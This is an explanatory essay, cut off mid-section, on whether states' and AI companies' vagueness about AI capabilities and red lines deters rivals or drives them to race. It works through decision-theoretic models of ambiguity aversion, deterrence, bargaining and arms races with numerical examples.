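# Strategic ambiguity about AI capabilities and intentions, and how ambiguity-averse rivals respond

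## Strategic ambiguity, and ambiguity as decision theorists use the word

Strategic ambiguity means deliberately leaving one's capabilities, intentions or red lines unclear. A red line is an act by a rival that a state says or hints it will punish or stop. Governments have long used ambiguity to maintain a threat without committing to carry it out. Britain, for example, does not say whether its missile submarines would fire after a nuclear attack had destroyed its government. That silence is part of its declaratory policy, meaning what a state says publicly about when it would use a weapon. The official US position leaves open whether American forces would defend Taiwan against a Chinese attack. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

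Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) gives states, and the companies that build the most capable systems, new things to be vague about. Whether their vagueness deters or alarms rivals depends partly on how people choose when they don't know the odds. Decision theorists have studied such choices for decades and call this condition ambiguity, which is a different sense of the word from the one in "strategic ambiguity".

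Strategic ambiguity is a policy that a government or company adopts. Ambiguity, in the decision theorist's sense, is the situation of a decision maker who cannot settle on one probability for an event. Either can exist without the other. Israel says nothing about its nuclear arsenal, yet nearly everyone believes that it has one, and a new president who publishes every plan may still be hard to predict. It is convenient to call the policy "vagueness" and keep "ambiguity", used alone, for the decision maker's situation.

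### Two urns

Daniel Ellsberg, a decision theorist at the RAND Corporation, gave the standard illustration in *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms* (1961). He asked readers to imagine two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. One urn holds exactly 50 of each. The other holds anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls, and the player does not know how many. The player draws one ball and wins $100 if it is the colour they bet on, and nothing otherwise.

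Within either urn, most people do not care which colour they bet on. But most would rather draw from the urn with 50 of each, whether the bet is on red or on black.

Each choice looks sensible alone, but no single probability fits both. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red, and again when betting on black, seems to think that each color has a chance below 50% in the unknown urn. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100%. The orthodox theory of rational choice, which the statistician Leonard Savage had put into axioms a few years earlier, holds that a reasonable person acts as if they had a definite probability for every event. People who choose as Ellsberg described do not, and many of them, including Savage, stood by their choices after Ellsberg had explained the conflict.

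This preference for known over unknown probabilities is called ambiguity aversion. People will give up some chance of winning to satisfy it. According to Ellsberg, many still bet on red from the known urn when it holds only 49 red balls and 51 black.

Ellsberg traced ambiguity to the amount, type and reliability of a person's information, and to whether the sources agree. A government may have extensive files on a rival and still face a great deal of ambiguity if the files contradict one another. He expected to find ambiguity in cases such as the results of research and development and "the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent", both of which are part of a contest over AI.

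He relied on informal questioning and called for controlled experiments. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reviews the experiments that followed. Students, business owners, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives all show the aversion. But it shrinks a good deal, without vanishing, when people price each bet separately instead of choosing between two side by side. This matters for any argument about rivals, because a government that faces a vague rival rarely has a clear one to compare it with.

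At long odds the preference can reverse. If the urns hold balls of ten colours and the bet pays only if one named colour comes up, the known urn, with ten balls of each colour, gives a 10% chance of winning. Ellsberg thought that a significant number of people would rather try the unknown urn, where the chance might be much higher. Machina and Siniscalchi report a similar pattern with losses. People tend to dislike ambiguity about a small chance of suffering a loss, but welcome it about a small chance of escaping one. So a government that already expects to lose a contest may see some hope in its rival's vagueness, and the label "ambiguity-averse" may fit it badly. All of this evidence also comes from individuals, many of them choosing over modest or hypothetical stakes. Applying it to governments is an assumption, though a plausible one, since individuals advise governments and make their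 decisions.

### Planning on the worst probability

Aversion to the unknown urn is a pattern of choice, and predicting what an ambiguity-averse rival will do requires a rule that generates it. The best-known rule comes from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, whose 1986 working paper became a journal article in 1989. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* suggests that a person betting on the unknown urn has too little information to form one probability, and so considers a prior set, which contains all the probabilities the person treats as possible. Under the maxmin rule, the person values each option by its expected payoff under the worst probability in the prior set, and chooses the option with the highest value.

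Suppose that a player trusts the experimenter not to have filled the unknown urn with an absurd mixture, and thinks that it holds between 30 and 70 red balls. The prior set for drawing red then runs from 30% to 70%. (To keep the sums simple, let the value of a bet be its average winnings in dollars.)

| Bet | Worst probability of winning | Value under the maxmin rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red, known urn | 50% | $50 |
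| Black, known urn | 50% | $50 |
| Red, unknown urn | 30% | $30 |
| Black, unknown urn | 30% | $30 |

The player chooses the known urn for either colour, as most people do. With this prior set, the player would still bet on red from the known urn if it held only 31 red balls, which is far more cautious than Ellsberg's figure of 49 implies.

The two bets in the table have different worst cases. The player values the bet on red as though the unknown urn held 30 red balls, and the bet on black as though it held 70 red balls. These cannot both be true, and the player need not believe either. The worst-case probability depends on the option, so changing the option can move it from one end of the prior set to the other.

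Gilboa and Schmeidler, who proposed the rule, also proved that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms behaves exactly as if they were using it with some prior set. The axiom that accounts for the caution is about hedging. If a person is indifferent between two options, a random mixture of the two must be at least as good as either. In the urn example, a player who tosses a coin to decide which colour to bet on has a 50% chance of winning from the unknown urn, whatever is in it, which raises the urn's value from $30 to $50.

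The proof derives the prior set from choices. It does not show how the set changes when someone issues a statement or declines to. The claim that a vague policy widens a rival's prior set is plausible, but anyone who applies the theory to states therefore has to defend it separately.

The maxmin rule is also only one of several models of caution. Ellsberg thought it too extreme to use alone, because someone who looks only at the worst case ignores any evidence about the other cases. His own rule takes a weighted average of an option's expected payoff under the decision maker's best guess and its expected payoff under the worst probability that still seems reasonable. The weight on the best guess grows with the decision maker's confidence in it. For the bet on red from the unknown urn, with a best guess of 50% and a worst case of 30%, a weight of one quarter on the best guess gives $35, and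 a weight of three quarters gives $45. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that this is in effect the maxmin rule with a narrower prior set (here 35% to 65% in the first case). A person who follows Ellsberg's rule acts as though the worst case were somewhat more likely than they think it is, so one cannot infer a rival's beliefs directly from its precautions.

Machina and Siniscalchi cover about a dozen models. In some, the decision maker considers every probability in the set and marks an option down for doing badly under some of them, rather than judging it only by its worst case. In another, by the economist Truman Bewley, one option beats another only if it is better under every probability in the set. If neither is, the model doesn't rank them, and Bewley assumes that people then stay with what they are already doing. The maxmin rule is the simplest of these to calculate with and makes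 the sharpest predictions, but a conclusion that holds only under that rule deserves less trust than one that also holds under a milder form of caution.

### What is vague, and whether anyone chose it

A government or company can be vague about its AI capabilities, its intentions, or its red lines. A company might decline to say how well an unreleased model finds security flaws in other people's software. A government might fund a very large AI programme without saying whether it wants economic growth, better defences, or a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in AI large enough to impose its will on rivals. It might also warn that it will not accept a rival's bid for dominance in AI without saying which step would bring a response or what the response would be. The dispute over whether states should threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects is largely about this last kind of vagueness.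 A government can be clear about one of these things and vague about another. For example, the strength of the US armed forces is well known, but whether a president would use them to defend Taiwan is not.

An actor that stays silent about its plans may or may not know what it will do. Sass (2013), in *Ellsberg Games and the Strategic Use of Ambiguity*, a doctoral thesis in economics, combined the two meanings of ambiguity by letting players in a game choose to be ambiguous towards opponents who dislike ambiguity. Her players can base their next move on a draw from an urn like Ellsberg's, whose contents they cannot see, so they know no more than their opponents about what they will do. One of her examples is a tax authority that chooses whom to inspect by a procedure too complicated for anyone, including the authority, to work out the odds, so its staff have no inside knowledge to sell.

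Sass contrasts this with a player who chooses a move, hides it, and carries it out, a case she leaves aside. Most discussion of strategic ambiguity between states seems to assume this second kind of player, a leader who has decided but won't say. But a government may well not have decided what it would do in a crisis, and outsiders would see the same silence in either case. A government that has decided could remove its rival's doubt by publishing its plan, if the rival believed it, but an undecided government has no plan to publish.

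Some uncertainty about AI would remain even if everyone were fully open. A company that has not yet trained its next model cannot say what that model will be able to do, and no one can say for certain how much a given lead in AI would be worth in a war. Suppose a rival's analysts put the chance that a competitor will gain a decisive advantage within a few years at between 10% and 70%, and that this range would shrink to between 25% and 45% if the competitor opened all its records. The competitor's vagueness then accounts for 40 of the 60 points of width, and a change of policy could affect only those. The other 20 come from the technology and would remain after any disclosure. The rival cannot easily tell the two portions apart, so it may mistake ignorance for concealment and infer bad intentions.

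In these terms, the dispute about vagueness and AI is about whether a rival will race, which means speeding up its AI development at the expense of safety and settlement, or hold back. A vague policy on the other side may widen the rival's prior set, and a cautious rival will act on the worst end of that set. Caution alone does not determine its choice, because, as with the urns, the worst end for someone who bets on red is the best end for someone who bets on black. The choice also depends on what the rival fears from racing, what it fears from holding back, and which of these fears the vagueness increases.

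Ellsberg also noticed that a rule like his tends to favour "present behavior" over new ventures, because the consequences of a familiar course seem better known, even when that course is very risky. A rival that is already racing may see racing as the familiar course, and so prefer to continue.

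## The argument that vagueness deters

Defenders of strategic ambiguity argue that a rival who does not know how strong the other side is, or how it would respond to a challenge, has more reason to hold back. The oldest version comes from Cold War strategy and does not depend on ambiguity in the decision-theoretic sense. Economists later added ambiguity aversion, which strengthens the argument only under conditions that a contest between states may not meet.

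### Threats that leave something to chance

Many threats would hurt the person who made them if they were carried out. A president who threatens all-out nuclear war over a minor act of aggression is also threatening his own country, so the aggressor may well doubt that he would go through with it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued that, as a rule, one must threaten that one will act. People who say only that they may act admit that they still have a choice, and the rival can guess that they would rather not hurt themselves when the time comes. If the rival goes ahead and nothing happens, the rival will be more confident in that guess.

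Schelling made an exception for threats whose outcome the threatener does not fully control. Suppose American forces go on alert whenever the Soviet Union makes an aggressive move, and each alert slightly raises the chance that a false alarm or a panicking officer will start a war. Soviet leaders then have a reason to hold back even if they are sure no president would choose war. Schelling compared this to two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to capsize the boat and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe the threat. But if the first starts rocking the boat, it may tip over even if neither wants it to.

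A threat of this kind can carry a small enough risk that a leader is willing to make it. If a leader threatens a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and the rival ignores the threat, there is still a 95% chance of avoiding war. The threat also keeps its force if the rival ignores it and no war follows, since surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't make the next round safer. But the threat works only if the danger is real, so a state that relies on it often enough will probably end up in the war it wanted to prevent.

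This argument does not support keeping one's intentions secret. Schelling thought the popular advice to "keep the enemy guessing" about whether the United States would respond to an attack was misconceived if the response remained for the United States to decide. The enemy could still guess that the Americans would prefer to do nothing after a modest act of aggression. Nor can a state raise the risk of war just by announcing that it has risen from 2% to 7%. It has to do something that makes events harder to control, such as stationing troops where they could hardly avoid a fight. In the terms of Sass's thesis, Schelling's threat depends on a leader really not knowing what will happen, rather than having decided and refusing to say.

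His argument does not need unknown odds either. His ideal device was a black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel would spin once a day, with a fixed probability of starting a war each time, until the Soviet Union met his demands. Soviet leaders would know the probability exactly, so they would face no ambiguity. He recognised that real crises are different, and described the brink of war as a curved slope where neither the person standing on it nor any onlooker can tell quite how great the risk of slipping is. The threat works in such crises too, whether or not people fear an unknown risk more than a known one.

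### Leaving the line undrawn

Supporters of vague red lines also have more practical reasons. A rival that knows exactly which act will bring a response can do everything short of that act. If it has to guess, it will leave a margin for error, and a cautious rival will leave a wide one. Similar reasoning lies behind proposals to leave thresholds for AI development vague. This reasoning assumes that the rival expects a response at some point. A rival that advances in small steps may guess that the other side won't go to war over any single step, and then an unstated line won't hold it back. A rival may also guess that the line is further off than it is and cross it by mistake.

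A state that has drawn no line also doesn't have to defend one. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) does not study vagueness, but its model shows why a state might avoid binding itself. A defender holds something that a challenger wants, and the challenger can't tell whether the defender cares enough to fight for it. The defender can stake its reputation on a public threat. If backing down would damage that reputation enough, even a defender who would rather concede will fight, and most challengers will stay away. But some will attack anyway, and the reluctant defender then has to fight a war it could have avoided. If backing down would do too little damage, defenders bluff, challengers sometimes test them, and some of these tests end in war.

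Sawada and colleagues propose a way for the defender to signal its resolve while staying free to back down. The defender commits in advance to a rule for sending signals, for example through costly steps that a law or an automated system triggers. They cite DEFCON, the US scale of military readiness, as an existing system with some of these features. The challenger learns how much the defender cares, but the defender still decides whether to fight. Wanting to avoid a binding threat is therefore not by itself a good reason to hide one's resolve.

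### Doubt in place of weapons

A state may deter rivals by being vague about what weapons it has, as well as about what it would do. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, set out to show that doubt about a country's weapons can substitute for the weapons themselves. An earlier model by the economist Joel Sobel treated military strength as fixed, so vagueness helped weak countries and frustrated strong ones. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the weak country chooses whether to arm.

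In their model, a big power with advanced weapons faces a small power that has none. The big power's leader may be a dove, who does not want to attack; a hawk, who wants to attack whether or not the small power has weapons; or an opportunist, who wants to attack only if it has none. The small power's leader is probably "normal", but there is a small chance that he is "crazy". A crazy leader is still rational, but he values weapons for more than self-defence and might, for example, share them with terrorists. Each leader knows his own type but not the other's.

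The game then runs as follows:

1. The small power decides whether to invest in weapons. The investment is costly and may fail.
2. The small power learns privately whether it has succeeded, and decides whether to admit inspectors. The inspectors never make mistakes and cost very little, but they can only look for weapons. They can't tell what type of leader they are dealing with.
3. The big power decides whether to attack.

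If inspections always reveal the truth, a small power without weapons faces attack from opportunists as well as hawks. It therefore always tries to arm if weapons are not too expensive. If inspections never happen, opportunists cannot tell whether the small power is armed, so some hold back. The small power gets some of the protection that weapons would give, often without paying for them. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt", and Saddam Hussein's Iraq is one of their examples.

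A small power that does have weapons also refuses to show them, even though showing them would deter an opportunist, because of what the big power would infer. A crazy leader enjoys having weapons in peacetime, so he has more to lose from an attack than a normal leader and is keener to show his weapons if that would prevent one. The big power would therefore conclude that a leader who showed his weapons was crazy, and it would rather fight a crazy leader now than leave him armed. So armed and unarmed leaders both refuse, and a refusal doesn't reveal whether a leader has weapons.

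The doubt has to have some basis. If normal leaders never armed, opportunists would have little to fear and would attack. If the big power never attacked, normal leaders would not bother to arm. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, a normal leader arms and the big power attacks, each with some probability. Baliga and Sjöström point out that this can happen without leaders choosing at random, as long as the big power does not know how costly a weapons programme is for the small one.

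An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose the big power's gain from attacking is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 10, so half of its possible leaders are doves. It loses a further 10 if it attacks an armed opponent. By leaving weapons in place, it loses 1 if the small power's leader is normal and 12 if he is crazy, and the chance that he is crazy is 10%. The small power loses 10 if it is attacked without weapons and 2 if it is attacked with them. It loses 1.6 by running a weapons programme, which succeeds half the time.

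| | Inspections always reveal the truth | Inspections never happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a normal leader tries to arm | 100% | 52% |
| Chance that the small power is armed | 50% | 28% |
| Chance of attack if the small power is unarmed | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of attack if the small power is armed | 10.5% | 40% |
| Overall chance of attack | 30% | 40% |

The small power keeps inspectors out because its chance of being attacked is lowest, at 40%, without inspections. If it showed that it had no weapons, the chance would rise to 50%, because every opportunist would attack. If it showed that it had weapons, the chance would rise to 60%, because the big power would think its leader crazy.

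Vagueness nearly halves the chance that the small power is armed, but in this example it also makes an attack more likely. The extra attacks come from opportunists with a good deal to gain, who would have left the small power alone if they had known it was armed. Baliga and Sjöström call these attacks mistakes. They could not say in general whether vagueness makes the small power better off, because that depends on how many opportunists make this mistake and how many of those with less to gain are deterred by the doubt. In this example, the small power is slightly better off because it spends less on weapons.

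Whether the big power gains from vagueness depends mostly on what weapons cost the small power. If they are cheap, the small power will probably arm whether or not anyone inspects it, and an opportunist would rather know whether it has. If they are very expensive, a normal leader of the small power will not arm even when inspectors would expose his weakness, so the big power has nothing to gain from vagueness. Vagueness leaves every type of big-power leader better off only when the cost is in between. With the numbers above, that is a narrow range from about 1.86 to 1.90, though other numbers would give a different one. At a cost of 1.6, hawks and doves prefer vagueness because they have already decided whether to attack and only want the small power to have fewer weapons, but some opportunists would rather have inspections.

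Because leaders differ in this way, the big power has something to communicate, and Baliga and Sjöström let it send a message before the small power decides whether to arm. Economists call such a message cheap talk because it binds nobody and doesn't directly affect payoffs, but it can still change what the small power does. Opportunists in the middle of the range send a tough message, in effect a demand for inspections. The small power responds by trying to arm, and shows its weapons if it gets any. Doves and hawks both send a conciliatory message, after which the small power arms less often and doesn't let inspectors in. The demand for inspections therefore makes proliferation more likely. This pattern breaks down if hawks are too common relative to doves, because the small power then suspects that a friendly message comes from a hawk.

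This happens because the big power can't credibly promise to leave an unarmed opponent alone. The lack of inspections substitutes for that promise, since an opportunist who doesn't know that the small power is unarmed is less likely to attack it. If the big power's promise were credible, the small power could safely allow inspections, and vagueness would lose this advantage.

### What ambiguity aversion adds

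Everyone in Baliga and Sjöström's model assigns a single probability to each thing they don't know. In the example, the big power puts the chance that its opponent is armed at 28%. Deterrence by doubt therefore does not need ambiguity aversion, but ambiguity aversion can strengthen it. If the big power can only place the chance somewhere between 15% and 45%, it plans on 45% under the maxmin rule. The chance of attack then falls from 40% to 34%, provided the share of armed leaders who are crazy stays the same, and the small power has less reason to arm.

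The result depends on what the ambiguity is about. If the big power cannot rule out that the small power's leader is crazy, it would lose 12 by leaving him armed but only 10 by attacking him, so its caution would favour an attack.

Insurance fraud is a simpler case. Lang and Wambach (2008), in *The fog of fraud*, asked why insurers publish so little about how often they check claims. Earlier theory had recommended announcing a rate of checks high enough to deter fraud. But one insurance executive told Lang and Wambach that publishing detailed figures might encourage more customers to commit fraud.

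In their model, a customer who has lost nothing can claim a loss. The insurer checks some claims, and a customer caught cheating gets no payment and pays a fine. Suppose the payment and the fine are both $1,000. If the insurer announces how often it checks, a customer who cares only about average winnings will cheat unless the rate is at least 50%. Now suppose the insurer doesn't announce its rate and checks 37.5% of claims, while customers think the rate could be anywhere between 30% and 50%. A customer who follows the maxmin rule plans on 50% and stays honest, so the insurer deters fraud with a quarter fewer checks. Lang and Wambach show that the effect also appears under a milder form of caution than the maxmin rule.

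Lang and Wambach found that insurers do better by not announcing a rate of checking only in certain cases. An insurer that has announced no rate decides whether to check claims after they arrive, and if nobody cheated, checking would waste money. Some fraud therefore always remains, whereas an insurer that could commit to a high enough rate would eliminate it. In the main case where silence is better, cheating is tempting, some insurers can check claims much more cheaply than others, and customers do not know which kind they have. The insurers who check also collect part of the fines. In the published article, *The fog of fraud* (2013), they concluded that even competition does not force insurers to reveal what they do, and that the finding is also relevant to tax enforcement.

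An honest customer knows there will be no payment and no fine. Only cheating has an ambiguous outcome, so caution favours honesty. A state that holds back often has no such certainty, because its safety still depends on what its rival does.

### A wider range of settlements

The same reasoning applies to bargaining. Suppose two states, A and B, can either divide something worth 1 between them or fight over all of it. A wins a fight with probability p, and fighting reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b.

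If both know p, A expects p − a from a fight and will accept any share at least that large. B expects 1 − p − b, so it will let A have up to p + b. Both will therefore accept any share for A between p − a and p + b, a range of width a + b. If p is 0.5 and each side's costs are 0.1, A's share can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

Now suppose that both know only that p is between p1 and p2, and that both follow the maxmin rule. A's worst case is p1, so it will accept any share of at least p1 − a. B's worst case is p2, so it will let A have anything up to p2 + b. The width of the range is now

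a + b + (p2 − p1).

If p could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, A's share can range from 0.2 to 0.8. That range is 0.6 wide, three times as wide as before. Each side bargains as though it would probably lose, though neither has to believe this, as with the two bets on the unknown urn.

The effect is smaller when the two sides are less cautious. If both follow Ellsberg's rule and put a weight of three quarters on a best guess of 0.5 and one quarter on the worst case, A's share can be anything from 0.35 to 0.65, a range of 0.3.

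A state that is vague about its own strength may know more about it than its rival does. Suppose A knows p is 0.5, while B knows only that it is between 0.3 and 0.7. A still wants at least 0.4, but B will let A have up to 0.8. The range of settlements both would accept is twice as wide as when both knew p, and all the added settlements are worse for B. This gives A a selfish reason to be vague, in addition to any interest in peace.

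The calculation assumes that each side is certain to receive what it agreed to. Suppose A accepts a share of 0.5, but B may break the agreement and take everything. If A thinks the chance of B keeping its word is between 30% and 90%, the maxmin rule values the settlement at 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A fight is worth 0.2 to A, so A fights. An agreement to slow AI development that a rival could secretly break would have the same weakness. If A's vagueness makes B less sure of A's strength and less sure that A will keep its word, both fighting and settling look worse to B, and we can no longer tell from the formula which B will choose.

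Under Bewley's rule, a side keeps to its present course unless another is better under every prior in its set, so it also matters whether the fight has already begun. If A and B are at peace, the result is the same as under the maxmin rule, and any division that gives A a share between 0.2 and 0.8 is stable. But if they are already fighting, A will stop only for a share above 0.6, and B will stop only if A's share is below 0.4. No settlement satisfies both, so the same ambiguity that protected the peace prolongs the fight.

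### When rivals disagree about the odds

Some writers on war conclude the opposite, that unclear commitments cause it. Their model starts in much the same way. Two sides dispute something they can divide, both would suffer losses in a war, and both dislike risk. If they agree on the odds, they can always do better than fight by giving each side a share equal to its chance of winning. Both will prefer this to a war, which would bring them the same share on average before losses, but with more risk. On this view, wars usually happen because the two sides disagree about who would win.

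Vague commitments can create such disagreements, especially when they involve a third party. Before 1914, Britain avoided a clear promise to defend France. German leaders thought Britain would probably stay out of a war on the continent, while French leaders expected its help. On this account, both sides were more confident than they would have been if they had agreed on what Britain would do.

If A puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts A's chance at 0.3, then with costs of 0.1 each, A demands at least 0.6 and B offers at most 0.4, so no settlement is acceptable to both. Bargaining fails because each side believes the number that is better for it. When 0.3 and 0.7 were the ends of a prior set that both sides shared, each side planned on the number that was worse for it, which left a very wide range of settlements.

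Caution can offset disagreement. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is between 0.5 and 0.9, and B thinks A's chance is between 0.1 and 0.5. The midpoints are still 0.7 and 0.3, but under the maxmin rule both sides plan on 0.5, and both would accept any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6.

The disagreement is therefore partly about psychology. The case for vagueness depends on governments seeing danger in an unclear situation, but German leaders in 1914 seem to have seen an opportunity in Britain's vagueness.

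### Rivals who plan ahead

Even a cautious rival may not respond to vague messages as their sender hopes. The economists Beauchêne, Li and Li found that a sender who decides in advance how messages will depend on the facts can gain by making their meaning ambiguous, because an ambiguity-averse receiver tends to retreat to the safest option. In *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, Cheng (2021) argued that this gain depends on the receiver failing to stick to a plan.

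His example is a politician who wants a voter to support the status quo. A new policy is equally likely to turn out well or badly, and on average it is the better choice, so the voter favours it. The politician commissions a study that will reveal the truth in code. One of two reports means that the policy is good and the other that it is bad, but nobody knows which is which. Whichever report arrives, the voter may reason that it could mean the new policy is certainly bad. Under the maxmin rule, the voter then supports the status quo.

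But the voter could have seen this coming. Before the study, a plan to choose the new policy regardless is better than a plan to choose the status quo regardless, because the reports contain nothing that the voter can use. A voter who makes that plan and keeps to it will ignore the study. Cheng proved a more general result: if both sides follow the maxmin rule and the receiver keeps to the best advance plan, a sender can do no better with ambiguous messages than with clear ones. (In the example, clear messages could win support for the status quo three quarters of the time.)

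The result has exceptions. A sender who is less averse to ambiguity than the receiver can sometimes gain from the difference, though not in the voter's case. Cheng also notes that, under one of the milder models of caution, a sender can gain even when both sides are equally averse. But he cites an experiment by Shishkin and Ortoleva with the same kind of coded message, in which most participants behaved like the voter who plans ahead. Governments write contingency plans, so they may behave like that voter too, though keeping to a plan is harder in a crisis than in a laboratory.

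Cheng's voter starts with an exact probability of 50%, and only the messages are ambiguous. A rival in a contest over an untried technology starts with a wide range of prior probabilities, much as an insurance customer starts without knowing what it costs the insurer to check a claim. A state that stays silent leaves that ambiguity in place, and Cheng's theorem does not rule this out as a way to deter. The theorem is a bigger problem for a state that issues confusing statements to unsettle a rival who otherwise has a fairly clear idea of the odds.

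## The argument that vagueness drives rivals to race

People who think vagueness causes arms races point out that a state can come to harm even if it holds back. They argue that when a state can't tell what its rival has or wants, holding back looks like its most dangerous option.

### The security dilemma

A step one state takes for its own safety can make another feel less safe, so that it responds in kind. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis, who gave the best-known account of it in the 1970s, stressed how hard it is to tell defensive measures from offensive ones. A missile shield, for example, protects a country's cities, but it would also protect them from retaliation if that country struck first. A rival that can't be sure what the shield is for builds more missiles, the first state takes the missiles as proof of hostility, and both end up poorer and more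 frightened. This spiral can happen even if neither side wants a war.

Defence ministries add to the pressure to race because they tend to prepare for what a rival could do rather than what it will probably do. They have some good reasons for this, since weapons take years to build and a rival's intentions can change with its leader. Officials also tend to get into more trouble for underestimating a threat than for overestimating it. This way of planning contributed to American fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union in the late 1950s.

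Planning of this kind resembles the maxmin rule, but it doesn't prove that the planner is ambiguity-averse. If being caught unprepared would be 100 times as bad as preparing, a planner who is certain the chance of an attack is exactly 2% will prepare too. Ambiguity makes the problem worse because the planner also worries about higher probabilities.

Jervis thought spirals happen partly because leaders don't understand them. If two governments both know that neither wants to arm unless the other does, they ought to be able to avoid an arms race. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that leaders who understand the spiral can still be caught in it if each is unsure what the other wants.

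### How fear of a few aggressive leaders spreads

In their model, two leaders decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A leader who builds incurs a cost, which can include money, political trouble and his own dislike of weapons, and he gains a little if the other leader did not build. A leader who holds back while the other builds loses a lot. Each leader knows his own cost but only the probabilities of the other's possible costs.

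Suppose each leader's cost of building is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, building alone brings a gain of 1, and being the only one to hold back brings a loss of 12. One leader in ten has a cost below 1 and will build whatever the other does. The other nine would prefer that neither side built.

A leader whose cost is 2 would hold back if he trusted his rival, but there is at least a 10% chance that the rival always builds. Holding back would cost him at least 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 on average. Building would cost him 2 minus a 90% chance of gaining 1, or 1.1 on average. So he builds, as does everyone else whose cost is below 2.1. That is 21% of leaders, so the chance of facing a rival who builds is now at least 21%, and leaders with somewhat higher costs have to reconsider.

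In general, a leader builds if his cost is below 1 + 11p, where p is the chance that his rival builds. Repeating the calculation gives the following:

| Round of reasoning | Leaders build if their cost is below | Share who build |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 2 | 2.10 | 21% |
| 3 | 3.31 | 33% |
| 4 | 4.64 | 46% |
| 5 | 6.11 | 61% |
| 6 | 7.72 | 77% |
| 7 | 9.49 | 95% |
| 8 | 10 (the maximum) | 100% |

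These rounds are steps in an argument that a leader could work through in an afternoon, before anyone had built anything. In 81% of pairs, neither leader would have built if he had been sure the other wouldn't. Both still build, at an average cost of 5.5 each, and neither gains an advantage.

Making the aggressive leaders rarer doesn't prevent this. If the gain from building alone is only about 0.094, fewer than 1% of leaders always build. Everyone still ends up building, though it takes 18 rounds instead of 8.

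Fewer leaders build weapons when the loss from being left behind is smaller. Using a simpler version of the model, *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) gives a formula for cases in which some leaders find weapons so costly that they would never build. With a gain of 1 and costs of up to 10, the share who build is 20% if the loss is 6, 33% if it is 8, and 50% if it is 9. Once the loss reaches 10, everybody builds. The title refers to Thomas Hobbes, who thought that a few people who enjoy conquest force everyone else to be aggressive in self-defence.

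Fear also stops spreading if leaders with low costs are rare enough, because a leader with a higher cost is then unlikely to meet one. It also spreads only when each leader is uncertain about the other's cost. In the example with a loss of 12, suppose one leader's cost becomes public. If it is above 2.1 (a 79% chance), there is an outcome in which he holds back and the other leader builds only if his own cost is below 1. One open government can therefore be enough to make restraint possible, but it doesn't guarantee restraint, because both will still build if each expects the other to.

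This is probably the best formal support for the view that vague intentions cause races. Baliga and Sjöström assume that mutual distrust causes the trouble, and they say their paper therefore can't settle the old dispute over whether the United States should have reassured or deterred the Soviet Union. Someone who thinks the rival is probably aggressive would reject that assumption.

Leaders in the model also know the odds exactly, so they face no ambiguity. Adding ambiguity makes many more of them build. When the loss is 8, a third of leaders build without ambiguity. If they are unsure of that share, and each follows the maxmin rule by planning for a share 10 percentage points above the true one, the share who build rises to 57%, because each leader's caution adds to the danger that the others must plan for. With a margin of 20 points, it rises to 80%.

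### What talking can change

Every leader in the model wants the other to hold back, whatever he plans to do himself. Even a leader who plans to build therefore has a reason to claim to be peaceful, which gives the other a reason to doubt such claims. Baliga and Sjöström found that cheap talk can still prevent most arms races if leaders who always build are rare.

Take the example in which the gain from building alone is about 0.094 and the loss from being left behind is 12. Before deciding, each leader now says either "Dove" or "Hawk". Leaders whose costs are between 1.5 and 2, who make up 5% of the total, say Hawk. The 15% with lower costs and the 80% with higher costs all say Dove. What they do next depends on both messages:

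- If both say Hawk, neither builds, because the messages show that neither is a leader who always builds.
- If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both build.
- If both say Dove, leaders with costs below 1.5 build, and leaders with costs above 2 hold back.

Saying Hawk usually leads to an arms race, but a leader who says it always learns what his rival is going to do, and leaders with costs between 1.5 and 2 care most about knowing this. In the earlier example, fear spread to the peaceful leaders through those who were only slightly more inclined to build. When some of those leaders identify themselves by saying Hawk, fear no longer spreads this way, and peaceful leaders can safely trust someone who says Dove.

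Without messages, both leaders always build, but with them, both hold back about 64% of the time. About 24% of the time, though, a peaceful leader holds back and the other builds after also saying Dove. Baliga and Sjöström see a real case of this in 1935, when Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of Britain's with no intention of respecting the limit.

The arrangement fails when aggressive leaders are common. If the gain is 1, so that one leader in ten always builds, no pair of dividing lines like 1.5 and 2 will work. Even when it succeeds, a leader who says Dove doesn't reveal whether he is very peaceful or very aggressive. The result supports talking to a rival over staying silent, but it doesn't support telling the rival everything.

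Other people's messages can make the fear worse. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström) describes an extremist who wants his country to be aggressive and knows how aggressive its leader already is. Everyone knows his motives, but his provocative speech still makes conflict more likely because each side expects the other to react to it. His silence does harm too, because the other side knows he may be quiet only because the leader is already too aggressive to need encouragement.

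### When the same caution leads to restraint

In all of these examples, falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps. The more likely a rival is to build, the more a leader wants to build. Economists call such choices strategic complements. Choices are strategic substitutes when a leader who expects his rival to be aggressive prefers to back off, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Baliga and Sjöström point out that uncertainty can keep the peace when choices are strategic substitutes, because it restrains greed.

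A leader's response to the chance p that his rival builds depends on the payoffs. Suppose he thinks p is somewhere between 20% and 60%. If the gain from building alone is 1 and the loss from being left behind is 8, he builds when his cost is below 1 + 7p. If the gain is 8 and the loss is 1, he builds when his cost is below 8 − 7p.

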